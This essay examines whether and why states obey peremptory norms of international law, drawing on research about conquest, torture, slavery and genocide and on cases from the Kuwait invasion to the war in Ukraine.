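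Hathaway and Shapiro suggest designing regimes to avoid such problems. If outcasting costs the participants too much, the regime can make it compulsory, as the Security Council did when it ordered sanctions on Libya over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie. Libya eventually handed over the suspects. If outcasting is too tempting, because domestic producers want foreign rivals shut out, the regime can require a ruling first or limit the penalty to the harm done. They find that regimes that let uninjured states take part almost always require a ruling, since cooperation could break down if every state punished others on its own judgment.

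Peremptory norms fit this scheme badly. The obvious states to respond are those the breach did not injure, but often no court can rule first and a veto blocks compulsory sanctions. Each government must then decide for itself whether a breach has occurred and what it will give up in response.

Exclusion also works only if it hurts the excluded state. In 2011 Hathaway and Shapiro cited Myanmar as a country so isolated that other states had little left to withdraw. Other states may also depend too heavily on a state to exclude it. Antigua won a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year. When Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, Antigua had not used this permission, and more than half of its imports came from the United States.

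Even an exclusion that harms the country may not hurt the people who ordered the breach. The condition treats a state as a single decision-maker that weighs its own future. A dictator who expects to lose power unless he crushes a minority may care very little about the country's trade in ten years, and he can usually shift the harm onto everyone else.

Excluding a violator, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting, cannot physically stop anyone. They give the example of a port that forbids an unsafe tanker to sail. If the crew casts off anyway, the port needs force to stop it. The problem is much worse with a massacre, because a trade boycott may take months to have any effect, and the victims will be dead by then. To save them, outcasting has to deter the massacre beforehand.

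Harsher penalties could also discourage cooperation that states would have offered without them. Scott and Stephan consider whether coercion has this effect in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, drawing on studies of contracts between individuals, which provide some evidence for it. The worry is reasonable for states that mostly comply, but less relevant to a government planning genocide, which has little goodwill to lose.

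### Reciprocity and its gap

Much of international law needs no organised punishment because a violator can expect the same treatment in return. Governments protect foreign diplomats partly because they have diplomats abroad. In 1942, after a raid on Dieppe, Germany shackled British and Canadian prisoners of war. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in reply, and by the end of 1943 both sides had stopped.

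Reciprocity works fairly well against aggression, since an attacker can expect the victim to fight back, although a weak victim's threat may not be much of a deterrent. It fails when a government harms its own people. If Chad tortures Chadians, Senegal gains nothing by torturing Senegalese, and doing so would put little pressure on Chad's government. Most of the eight norms on the International Law Commission's list deal largely with what governments do to people under their control.

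The law also forbids retaliation in kind, and not only for genocide. Under the Vienna Convention, when one party breaks a humanitarian treaty, another may not respond by suspending the provisions that protect people. These rules are plainly right, but they deny states the easiest and most automatic way to enforce the norms they call most important.

Hathaway and Shapiro answer that states can punish a violation by denying the violator other benefits, rather than by committing the same violation in return. A European government that tortures prisoners, for example, risks expulsion from the Council of Europe in an extreme case, and with it the loss of the benefits of membership. They call such penalties cross-countermeasures. The Montreal Protocol uses them too. A state that breaks it may lose the right to trade in the chemicals the treaty controls, while the other members continue to protect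 the ozone layer.

In both cases the penalty depends on cooperation about something else. A promise not to torture does not by itself give other states anything to withhold. Peremptory norms bind all states, but the penalty for breaking them is much weaker for states that belong to few organisations and trade with few partners.

### Norms written into national law

A government is easier to restrain if its own officials have reasons to apply the norm. According to Harold Koh, an American international lawyer whose work Goldsmith and Levinson describe, officials acquire those reasons through internalisation. Legislators copy an international rule into domestic law, judges and civil servants interpret it, and officials come to obey it as part of their own country's law.

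Switzerland voted against article 53 in 1969, but its 1999 constitution goes unusually far by forbidding any constitutional amendment that violates the "mandatory provisions of international law". Swiss citizens can force a national vote on an amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, but parliament must first declare the proposal invalid to the extent that it breaks this rule.

The bar has had some effect. In 1996, even before the new constitution, parliament stopped a proposal to expel, without appeal, asylum seekers who had entered illegally. It held that the proposal broke the ban on returning people to persecution, which the Swiss authorities treat as mandatory although the ILC's list omits it. In 2015 parliament considered a proposal to deport foreign criminals that included its own short definition of peremptory norms, in effect an attempt by the campaigners to narrow the norms by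 a national vote. Parliament struck out the definition and put the rest to voters, who rejected it.

The bar covers very little, however. In 2009 Swiss voters passed a ban on building minarets. The authorities had allowed the vote because they thought the ban conflicted with ordinary human rights treaties but not with a peremptory norm. Parliament also applies the bar itself, so the protection depends on politicians being willing to refuse a vote that 100,000 voters have requested. Switzerland is also less likely than some other countries to try to legalise something like slavery.

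Adoption matters more where it gives a court power over individuals. Senegal's courts first ruled that they could not try Hissène Habré for torture in Chad, because no Senegalese statute gave them jurisdiction over torture committed abroad. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and after the ICJ's ruling of 2012 Senegal and the African Union set up a special court in Dakar. It convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison. Unlike trade sanctions, which mostly hurt the public, a prison sentence punishes the person responsible. But Habré had lost power in 1990, and the prospect of a trial does less to deter a ruler who is confident that he will never leave office or travel.

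Subordinates may take the law more seriously. A guard who refuses to beat a prisoner may lose his job, and another guard will do the beating. Refusing becomes safer if he expects his colleagues to refuse too and thinks a prosecutor may one day ask who obeyed the order. National law can coordinate the people inside a government much as a clear international rule can coordinate bystanders.

### Reputation and habit

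*The Promise of International Law*, a critical review of a realist book, argues that rational states value a reputation for keeping their legal obligations. A government with such a reputation can make better bargains because others trust its promises, so it has a reason to comply even when no one organises a boycott.

The argument from reputation is strongest for treaties that resemble one another. A state that cheats on one arms agreement will have trouble negotiating the next. A reputation for torture may harm a state much less, since lenders care whether a government pays its debts and can check that directly. An invasion, however, gives neighbours an obvious reason to fear another.

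The explanations so far take a government's aims as given and describe what might stop it from pursuing them. Constructivists, whose views Goldsmith and Levinson summarise, think that international law also shapes those aims. Governments argue in legal terms, train officials in those terms and judge one another by them, and over time they come to see some options as unacceptable. For example, governments once protected the slave trade as a valuable national industry, but few ministers today would even consider whether reopening it would be profitable.

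That is a real change, and it would be odd to call it a series of successful calculations. But governments can learn the language without changing their aims. A foreign ministry may sincerely condemn torture while the interior ministry continues to use it. The condemnation still has some use, because judges, journalists and disaffected officials can quote it, but it doesn't prove that the norm has changed what the government wants.

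### Would they have behaved the same way without it?

Realists reply that states mostly obey because they don't want to do otherwise. *The Limits of International Law* (Goldsmith and Posner, 2005) argues that international law is a product of states pursuing their interests, and that it does not pull them towards compliance against those interests. *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (Posner and Goldsmith, 2021) says that the idealistic view the book criticised is "in shambles". Goldsmith and a co-author have also extended these doubts to constitutional law.

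Genocide is a strong example for the realists. Most governments have never wanted to destroy an ethnic group, and many that might have wanted to would have lost more than they gained, so the fact that they did not commit genocide is weak evidence that the law restrained them. Goldsmith and Levinson similarly point out that many states that joined the treaty against landmines had neither a use for such weapons nor the money to develop them.

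Realists can accept some of the other mechanisms, because a government that keeps a norm for fear of losing trade is still pursuing its interests. *The Promise of International Law* also assumes that states are self-interested, and finds that the law can change what they do. The narrower and more useful disagreement is about whether a government would have acted differently without the norm. On Goldsmith and Posner's account it usually would not have, but on Hathaway and Shapiro's it might have, because other states would have had no common reason to exclude it without an agreed rule.

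Constructivists reply that states' lack of interest in conquest also needs explaining. Before the First World War, European governments regularly treated annexation as a normal reward for winning a war. If most governments no longer want their neighbours' land, the norm may be one of the causes. But nuclear weapons, nationalism and the declining economic value of territory are also plausible causes, and they changed over much the same period.

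The realists are probably right about most governments most of the time, at least on genocide and slavery. Their account is less persuasive where governments are repeatedly tempted to break a norm, as when they interrogate suspected terrorists or want to seize a disputed province. If a norm affects behaviour at all, it must do so in these cases. Even a correct explanation of behaviour would leave open whether states ought to obey. A review of *Law for States* on Jotwell, a website where academics review legal scholarship, similarly objects that game theory may explain why states comply but cannot settle the normative status of law.

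### How one might tell the accounts apart

Peremptory norms are unusually hard to study because they bind every state, so researchers have no outsiders to use for comparison. With a treaty, they can compare members with states that stayed out, though governments that meant to behave well anyway are more likely to join. An absence of punishment is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the threat of punishment worked or that no state was tempted to break the norm. Better evidence comes from changes in a condition that matters in one explanation of compliance but not in another.

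If states comply only because their interests happen to coincide with the norm, neither easier detection of violations nor a new criminal statute should change their behaviour. If they fear exclusion, they should behave worse when they can hide a breach, when they trade little, or when an ally on the Security Council can protect them. If they comply out of reciprocity, an army should treat prisoners better when the enemy holds some of its own soldiers. If they comply because they have adopted the norm domestically, their restraint should follow changes in national law and continue even if other countries lose interest in the norm.

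The coordination account predicts that a public ruling will change what bystander governments do even if it contains no new facts, because each government learns that all the others have heard it too. Researchers could test this with the ICJ's judgment against Myanmar, since most governments had known the main facts for years. They would have to look for new action by governments that had held back, and rule out other reasons for it, such as a change of leader.

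The best evidence of socialisation comes from private records made when a violation would have benefited the state and officials thought nobody would find out. Public speeches reveal little, because cynical and sincere governments will both condemn torture. The norm had probably shaped the officials' aims if they never considered a violation or rejected it because it was wrong, but it had not if they discussed only the risk of exposure.

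In the American torture memoranda of 2002, officials considered particular techniques in detail, so the norm had not kept them from discussing the subject. But they also wanted legal approval before they went ahead, which is hard to explain if the law was irrelevant once their interests changed. The interrogators wanted protection from American prosecutors, which is better evidence that the norm had been adopted into domestic law than that officials feared other states. This evidence is limited, because the law made officials obtain a legal opinion and the opinion then let them proceed. Officials in a country without independent prosecutors might not have sought one.

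## How often are the norms broken?

To test any explanation of why states comply, researchers need to count violations. They can count conquests fairly well, because a government cannot easily hide that it has seized land, but they count torture badly, because officials usually torture in private and deny it afterwards. The counts also don't match the law closely. Coding an event as a "mass killing", as a political scientist might, doesn't establish that a state broke a peremptory norm. Courts can establish this, but they examine individual cases rather than trends.

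### Conquest since 1816

The International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the prohibition of aggression, and conquest is only the most obvious form of aggression. *The Prohibition of Annexations and the Foundations of Modern International Law* treats the ban on annexing territory as basic to the modern legal order but finds great confusion about the ban's doctrinal status. Studies of conquest therefore examine compliance with a prohibition that overlaps with a peremptory norm but may not be identical to it.

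Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that states had largely stopped using force to move borders. He listed 93 wars over territory between 1648 and 1945, about 80 per cent of which redistributed land, and 40 between 1946 and 2000, of which only 30 per cent did. He found no major success in taking territory by force from 1976 onwards. But he warned that his criteria for including wars changed at 1945, and he did not claim that the difference was statistically significant.

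Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2006), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, object that Zacher paid too much attention to whether invasions succeeded. They argue that a failed invasion also violates a norm against taking land by force. By that standard, Zacher's list contains 40 violations since 1945, 13 of them after 1975.

Hathaway and Shapiro assembled another series for their book *The Internationalists* (2017). With the help of eighteen law students, they examined all known cases since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict. They divide the series at 1928, when states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a treaty that outlawed war. Their article *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, which Gulf News reprinted, gives these averages:

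| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | one every 10 months | one every 4 years |
| Territory taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| A state's yearly risk of suffering a conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The risk to each state fell more than the number of conquests did, because there are now many more states. In the two decades between these periods, states kept conquering territory, but almost all of it later went back to its former holders. The Allies also reversed seizures from before the Second World War, including Japan's conquest of Manchuria and Italy's of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union was the exception and kept significant gains.

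Using 1928 as the dividing line matters a good deal because a single average for 1816–1928 hides changes within that period. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* points out that in Hathaway and Shapiro's own data, the area conquered per decade levelled off after the 1890s and then declined. Goettlich, in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also finds restraint about conquest among nineteenth-century empires, long before any treaty outlawed war.

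The political scientist Dan Altman doubts that conquest declined as much as these studies suggest. For *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he collected data on attempts as well as successes. Attempts to take whole countries had become very rare, but attempts to take parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large territory, whereas today's challengers more often use what political scientists call a *fait accompli*, seizing a small area and hoping that the victim won't fight for it.

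Estimates of how often territorial conflicts redistribute land depend heavily on coding rules. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) compares the datasets. In Zacher's data, 27 per cent of territorial conflicts between 1951 and 2000 redistributed land, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in earlier half-centuries. When Altman applied consistent rules, the figure for 1951 to 2000 was 59 per cent. His data also show that challengers became more careful about their targets. Before 1980, 28 per cent of attempts were on land with no inhabitants and 31 per cent on land with no garrison. After 1980, both figures were 60 per cent.

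Altman concludes that states avoid seizing territory when doing so is likely to start a war, but are much less reluctant to change borders. This weakens the claim that borders have become sacred more than it weakens the ban on aggression, which exists mainly to prevent war. Still, a government that seizes an undefended island by force violates the UN Charter, even though this is the kind of violation other states are least likely to resist.

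Hensel and colleagues also tested the effects of the treaties themselves over two centuries. Some treaties, such as the Organisation of African Unity's 1963 charter, guarantee existing borders in general. Others, including the UN Charter, forbid only taking territory by force. Armed conflict over territory was less common under general guarantees, but low-level conflict was more common under treaties that banned only force. In the published version, *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, they found that the strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm, not directly from the treaties. This fits the idea that bystanders do much of the enforcement. The increase in conflict under the narrower treaties is harder to interpret, because governments may sign them mainly where they already fear an attack.

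### Wars between states in 2025

Altman has since extended his data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which announces his book *Taking Territory*. The only measure for 2025 is a cruder one, the number of armed conflicts between states. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish project whose definitions most researchers use, recorded eight, up from two in 2023 and the most since its series began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). The count depends on definitions, and SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* lists six for 2025, up from three in 2024.

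These figures don't measure conquest. Iran and Israel, for example, bombed each other without trying to take each other's land. But in most wars between states at least one side is using force unlawfully, so the rise suggests that states are breaking the ban on force more often. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also reports that several dormant border disputes turned violent.

Russia's war against Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths that the Uppsala program recorded. Russia is trying to take large, populated and defended territory, and Altman had found that such attempts were in decline. The war shows that a state may still attempt a large conquest, though one such war does not bring back the nineteenth-century rate of conquest.

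Governments have also changed how they describe their wars. In the nineteenth century, about 65 per cent of wars between states were accompanied by a declaration of war. O'Mahoney reports that the figure since 1945 is 9 per cent on one count and zero on another. Of the participants in wars since 1945, 47 per cent have asked the Security Council for authority to use force, notified it that they were acting in self-defence, or both. He attributes these changes to war no longer being accepted as a legitimate way to settle disputes. States now present their wars as something else, prefer small seizures to large ones, and withhold recognition from conquests. Between 1932 and 2014 he finds 21 cases in which states considered withholding recognition from the results of force, and ten in which they continued to withhold it. If he is right, a norm can change much of how states behave without ending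 the violence.

### Torture, or reports of torture?

Nobody has a count of torture comparable to the count of conquests. Researchers mostly read the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International and grade each country. Oona Hathaway graded torture in the same way, on a five-point scale, for *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), a study of several kinds of abuse in 166 states. She compared states that had joined the 1984 convention against torture with states that had not. Members did no better on average, and in some comparisons they did worse. She argued that a government can earn credit for joining a treaty without changing what its police do.

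The governments that join the convention may also have differed from the others before they joined. James Vreeland found in 2008 that dictatorships with several political parties torture more than those with one or none, and are also more likely to join. He argued that people in multiparty dictatorships have enough freedom to oppose the government, which leads it to repress them, and enough influence to get a treaty signed. Simply comparing members with non-members would then make the convention look harmful even if it had no effect.

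Daniel Hill tried to deal with this problem in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010). He matched each member state with a non-member that was similar in other measured respects, such as wealth and political system. Members of the torture convention still had worse records. But matching accounts only for measured differences, and researchers can't measure how much a government privately intends to torture, which is probably the difference that matters most. Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that the convention did help in countries that were partly democratic or had some recent experience of democracy, where activists and judges had both a reason and some power to use it.

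All of these studies depend on the reports meaning the same thing from year to year. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that they don't. Monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. In simplified form,

reported abuse = actual abuse + strictness of the monitors.

If reported abuse stays at 3 while strictness rises from 1 to 2, actual abuse has fallen from 2 to 1. But the reports alone are not enough to separate actual abuse from strictness. Fariss therefore added records of extreme events, such as genocides and mass killings, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. He assumed that the standard for those records had stayed constant, and let the standard for the annual reports vary. He estimated that respect for human rights had improved in recent decades, and that parties to the torture convention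 had better human rights records than other states.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov answered in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018) by replacing all the model's data on lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers. They got the same improvement, so the upward trend evidently came from the records of mass killing. When they let every indicator have a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared.

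Fariss is surely right that monitors have become stricter, and his work is a good reason to distrust the older findings that treaty members do worse. But the trend he reports is weak evidence that torture in particular has declined. Better monitoring can uncover more torture and also lead police to hide some of it. Darius Rejali's history *Torture and Democracy* (2007) describes how police under public scrutiny turned to techniques that leave few marks, such as electric shocks and forced standing.

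Current measures have the same weaknesses. The Varieties of Democracy project asks experts on each country to rate how free its people are from torture, but the experts' standards may rise too. The World Organisation Against Torture's Global Torture Index, launched in 2025, rates the risk in only 26 countries. In 2014 Amnesty International said that it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. A country with one case counts the same in that figure as a country with thousands. But most countries had joined the convention by then, so the figure does show that breaches of the ban were common even among the states that had promised most clearly to obey it.

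### Slavery after abolition

In 1860 the United States census counted nearly four million people as slaves, and courts enforced their owners' title to them. No country's law allows one person to own another today. Mauritania, usually described as the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981.

A state can abolish slavery without making it a crime. Mauritania introduced criminal penalties only in 2007. Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain compiled the relevant laws of all 193 UN members for *Antislavery in Domestic Legislation* (2020) and found that 94 states, or 49 per cent, appeared to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade, and 112 states appeared to have no criminal penalty for forced labour. Nearly all states had laws against human trafficking, which usually means recruiting or moving people to exploit them, but those laws may not apply to a farmer whose enslaved workers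 were born on his land.

These gaps are serious, but a state without a statute against slavery is not claiming that slavery is lawful. Prosecutors can sometimes use laws against kidnapping or assault, and no government in the database was contracting out of the ban. The study measures how far states have put the norm into national law, which is one way to give officials a reason to apply it, but it does not count how many people are enslaved.

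The International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the campaign group Walk Free estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021. That was 2.7 million more than their estimate for 2016, but because the world's population also grew, the rate rose only from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people. The organisations combined household surveys with records of individual cases, so the figure is rough.

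Forced labour is work that a person does under threat and has not volunteered for. Slavery is legally narrower because it requires control like that of an owner over property. Only about 3.9 million of the estimated 27.6 million people in forced labour were working under compulsion by a state, for example in abusive prison labour. Private employers and traffickers exploited the rest. States may also be responsible for some of that private exploitation, but the estimate cannot show how much. The ban has clearly ended the legal ownership of people, but it is much less certain whether it has reduced the number of people forced to work.

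### Genocide and mass killing

Researchers who study genocide usually include killings that the legal definition doesn't cover. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff examined 126 internal wars and government collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. She found a genocide or a "politicide" (the mass killing of people for their political opposition) in 35 of them. Politicide falls outside the legal definition, though it may be a crime against humanity.

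The two approaches can give very different results, as they do for Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of perhaps 1.7 million people between 1975 and 1979, and nearly every researcher's list of genocides includes them. But most of the victims belonged to the same ethnic group as their killers. In 2018 a special court convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against minorities, mainly the Vietnamese and the Cham. The judges treated the other killings as different crimes.

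The Uppsala program's series on "one-sided violence" counts civilians whom governments or organised armed groups have deliberately killed since 1989, whether or not the killers intended to destroy a group. The number rose from 14,200 in 2024 to about 76,500 in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Most of the increase came from Sudan, where a paramilitary coalition took the city of El Fasher in Darfur and reportedly massacred its inhabitants.

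Governments committed almost 5,900 of the 2025 killings, or about 8 per cent, according to Rustad. That was an increase on 2024, partly because of violence after an election in Tanzania. Because governments committed such a small share, the total is a poor measure of how well states obey the ban. People who take part in a massacre by rebels can face criminal trials, but a state is in breach only if it directed the massacre, helped with it or failed in its own duty to prevent it.

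The series also omits some of the deaths that matter most in genocide cases. It leaves out people who die of hunger or disease, so a government could destroy a group by siege and starvation and hardly appear in the figures for one-sided violence. It counts most civilians killed in bombardments of military targets as battle deaths, which is why Rustad lists the bombardment of Gaza among the main causes of battle deaths in 2025.

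The list of violations confirmed by courts is much shorter. The ICJ made its first finding of genocide in 2007, about the massacre at Srebrenica. International criminal courts have convicted individuals of genocide in Rwanda and Bosnia. In January 2025 the United States declared that Sudan's main paramilitary force had committed genocide, and that September a United Nations commission of inquiry reached the same conclusion about Israel in Gaza, which Israel rejects. Both findings may be correct, but neither is a court judgment.

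Neither the researchers' series nor the court rulings show a steady decline. The deaths come in bursts, and a single event, such as the killings in Rwanda or El Fasher, can account for more deaths than many quieter years combined. An average over two or three decades therefore depends heavily on the year it starts.

### The selection problem

Suppose that law has no effect on what governments do, and that 5 per cent of them want to do one thing and 40 per cent want to do another. Only a ban on the first could become peremptory, because only that ban would have the support of nearly every state. Governments would then break the peremptory norm one-eighth as often as an ordinary ban on the second, even though neither rule changed what anyone did.

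George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states keep most of their treaties partly because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The problem is worse for peremptory norms because a norm gains that status only if a very large majority of states accepts it, so these norms tend to prohibit conduct that few governments still wish to defend in public.

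Selection can also make a norm look less effective than it is. Governments wrote the convention against torture because torture was widespread, and diplomats are unlikely to draft a treaty against something that nobody does. A norm can therefore have a bad record because it forbids something governments are strongly tempted to do. Violations might have been more common without the norm, but researchers cannot observe what would have happened in its absence.

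John Mueller applies the selection argument to conquest in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Hathaway and Shapiro's book. He thinks the First World War had already turned much of the world against war, and that the 1928 pact wrote down a norm that existed without it. In his view, the following eighty years would have looked much the same if no state had ratified the pact. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that this makes it hard to explain why legal rules and state practice changed so quickly in the 1930s and 1940s. They give the example of the United States, which relied on the pact when it refused to recognise Japan's conquests in China.

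### Nuclear weapons, trade and American power

Even if the law reduced conquest, other causes also contributed. A state with nuclear weapons, or with an ally that has them, is dangerous to attack. Trade has also made conquest less attractive, because a government can buy oil or grain more cheaply than it can seize and hold the land that produces it. After 1945 the United States had the means to protect many borders, and in 1991 it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

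None of these explains the whole decline. Nuclear weapons came half a century after conquest began to level off, and many weak states without a nuclear ally have survived. Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 but still went to war. American power explains the liberation of Kuwait better than the survival of borders where the United States had little at stake.

Hathaway and Shapiro accept that these causes matter but argue that each assumes force no longer creates legal rights. They say that states use nuclear weapons to deter attacks rather than to conquer their neighbours, and that trade pays better than annexation because conquests no longer "stick". This is partly convincing, because other states' refusal to accept a conquest lowers its value, so the economic explanation may depend on the legal one. But a government may also refrain from nuclear conquest because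 the bombs would ruin the land it wanted.

Their best evidence is that the Allies restored borders after the Second World War. Nuclear deterrence and trade do not explain why the victors returned land that others had seized long before the war reached them, but a 1928 rule against conquest explains it well. American power is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the United States helped write that rule and was strong enough to apply it in 1945. The Soviet Union was strong enough to take territory despite the rule. The Americans may have relied on the law to decide which borders to restore, but the law alone may not have been enough to make any state restore them.

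### Has anyone measured the effect of peremptory status?

Hathaway and Shapiro test what changed after states outlawed war in 1928, and Zacher and Altman test whether states respect borders. None of these studies isolates the effect of peremptory status, and no published study seems to. Nobody knows exactly when the ban on aggression became peremptory, but it was not in 1928 or 1945.

The torture studies compare members of the torture convention with non-members, but the peremptory ban binds both groups. If the ban restrained every government equally, the comparison would show no difference, even though the ban was working. Hathaway's and Hill's results are therefore evidence about the effect of joining the convention, but they cannot show that the wider prohibition of torture is useless.

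A better test would look at agreements, because peremptory status directly makes some of them void. In O'Mahoney's comparison, peace treaties ended more than 70 per cent of wars between states before 1950 but only 15 per cent after that. The drop is suggestive, because governments would probably sign fewer peace treaties if they knew that a treaty confirming a conquest would have no legal force. But article 53 of the Vienna Convention dates from 1969, well after the drop, and a separate article already makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by unlawful force. O'Mahoney's own explanation, that war itself had become illegitimate, does not depend on peremptory status.

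Researchers would need two prohibitions with similar content and support, only one of them peremptory, to isolate the effect of peremptory status. Torture and lesser cruelty come close, since the 1984 convention forbids both but the ILC's list names only torture. The American torture memoranda depended on that distinction, but American law also punished torture more severely, so the fear of prison is enough to explain the officials' caution.

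## What happens when a powerful state breaks one?

A powerful state that uses force unlawfully almost always claims that the force was lawful. In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. When Nicaragua sued, the United States said it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected this defence in 1986. It also held that the ban on force was still customary law even though states often broke it. The judges reasoned that when a state appeals to an exception within a rule, this serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the exception does not cover what the state did.

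The argument is good, because a government that pleads self-defence concedes that it needed a justification, and other states can check whether the justification is true. But it concerns only the survival of the rule. The United States had already withdrawn from the case. It then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply, and it never paid compensation. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 after a change of government.

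### When does an excuse stop helping?

Suppose a government claims that self-defence allows it to attack any country that might threaten it in twenty years. Hardly any war would be illegal on that reading. The ban stays as it was if other states reject the claim, but if they accept it, the ban loses most of its content without anyone having repealed it. The Court's argument therefore depends heavily on how other governments respond.

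In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about how a norm applies to a case from disputes about whether it is valid at all. An invader that claims self-defence is disputing how the norm applies. Disputes of this kind can leave a norm as strong as before, or even strengthen it by making clearer what it requires. If an invader instead claims a right to conquer weaker neighbours, it is disputing the norm's validity, and widespread disputes of that kind tend to weaken the norm.

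Some attackers give reasons unrelated to law. The judges in the Nicaragua case noted that American officials had also justified intervention by a country's ideology or the level of its weapons. The judges treated such remarks as statements of policy, which could not count towards a new legal rule. That is sensible if the same government also offers a legal defence. If it stops offering one, its conduct no longer confirms the existing rule, which then has to rest on what other states say and do.

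### Four invasions

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The Security Council demanded withdrawal the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. Iraq first said that Kuwaiti revolutionaries had invited its army, then claimed Kuwait as a historical part of Iraq and annexed it. The Council unanimously declared the annexation void. In November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991, and by the end of February an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out. Iraq paid about $52 billion in compensation, completing the payments in 2022.

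The UN Charter's system worked here much as its designers intended, but it needed unusual luck. The Soviet Union, which had long armed Iraq, voted to authorize force, and China abstained when it could have vetoed the resolution.

In 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq without a new authorisation. They argued that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force. France, Russia and most international lawyers disagreed, because the Council had not decided to revive it. But the two invaders could veto any condemnation, and no government imposed sanctions on them. Two months after the invasion, the Council acknowledged them as occupying powers and lifted the embargo on Iraq, without ruling on the war. Their legal argument could apply only to Iraq, so it did less damage to the ban than claiming a general right of preventive war would have.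 The United States had announced such a right in 2002, but Britain declined to rely on it.

In 2014 Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it after a hurried referendum. Russia said that Ukraine's ousted president had invited its troops and that Crimeans were exercising self-determination. It was therefore citing one peremptory norm to excuse its breach of another, the ban on aggression. The sanctions that followed were mild, and the next year European energy companies agreed to help build a second gas pipeline from Russia under the Baltic.

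In February 2022 Russia recognised two breakaway "republics" in eastern Ukraine, then invaded three days later, claiming to defend them. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on the invasion, so the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. The ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia has continued to attack in violation of that order (Quell, 2026, *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary as the international legal framework is strained*). Western governments armed Ukraine, froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and cut off much of their trade with Russia, while China and India bought more Russian oil. In September 2022 Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions.

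| | Security Council | General Assembly | Sanctions on the invader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990 | Voided the annexation and authorised force | Left the main decisions to the Council | Compulsory for all states | Iraq expelled in seven months |
| Iraq, 2003 | No condemnation | No vote on the invasion | None | Occupation, then a new Iraqi government |
| Crimea, 2014 | Russian veto | 100 to 11 against recognition, 58 abstentions | Limited, by Western states | Russia still holds it |
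| Ukraine, 2022 | Russian vetoes | 141 to 5 against the invasion, 143 to 5 against the annexations, 35 abstentions each time | Heavy, by Western states and some allies | Russia holds about a fifth of the country |

The identity of the invader explains these differences better than the strength of its legal case. Iraq in 1990 had no veto and few allies. Russia had a veto and nuclear weapons, so other states turned to sanctions and arms deliveries to Ukraine. In 2003 no state was willing to cut the United States off from the world economy. The invaders of 2003 also claimed no territory, so other states had no annexation to reject. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America condemned Russia in 2022 but refused to join the sanctions, and their diplomats often mentioned the 2003 invasion of Iraq when asked why.

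### Would a peace deal recognise the conquest?

By early December 2026 Russia and Ukraine had reached no settlement. *Zelensky Says He Is Making a ‘Very Big Compromise’ to Putin* (Cook, 2026) reports that Russia still wants a deal that legitimises its control of four regions, including land that Ukraine holds. Ukraine is willing to freeze the war along the current front line, but says its constitution forbids ceding territory. The American envoy Jared Kushner told reporters on 1 December that the United States was still seeking a common position with Ukraine and the Europeans before talks with Russia (The Kyiv Independent, *Trump's Ukraine negotiators face bipartisan pushback during closed-door Senate briefing*, 2026).

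The American proposals have changed in ways that matter legally. A 28-point plan that became public in November 2025 would have had Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk "recognised as de facto Russian, including by the U.S.", as quoted in Free Russia Foundation's *The “Plan” Doesn’t Reflect the Actual Situation on the Battlefield*. Ukraine would also have withdrawn from the part of Donetsk it still held. Euromaidan Press' *Trump’s plan* reports that this part would have become "internationally recognised as territory belonging to the Russian Federation". Belfer Center's *A Flawed Path to Peace* (2025) recommended deleting even the plan's promise that Ukraine's sovereignty "will be confirmed", because Ukraine is already sovereign and the promise implied some doubt.

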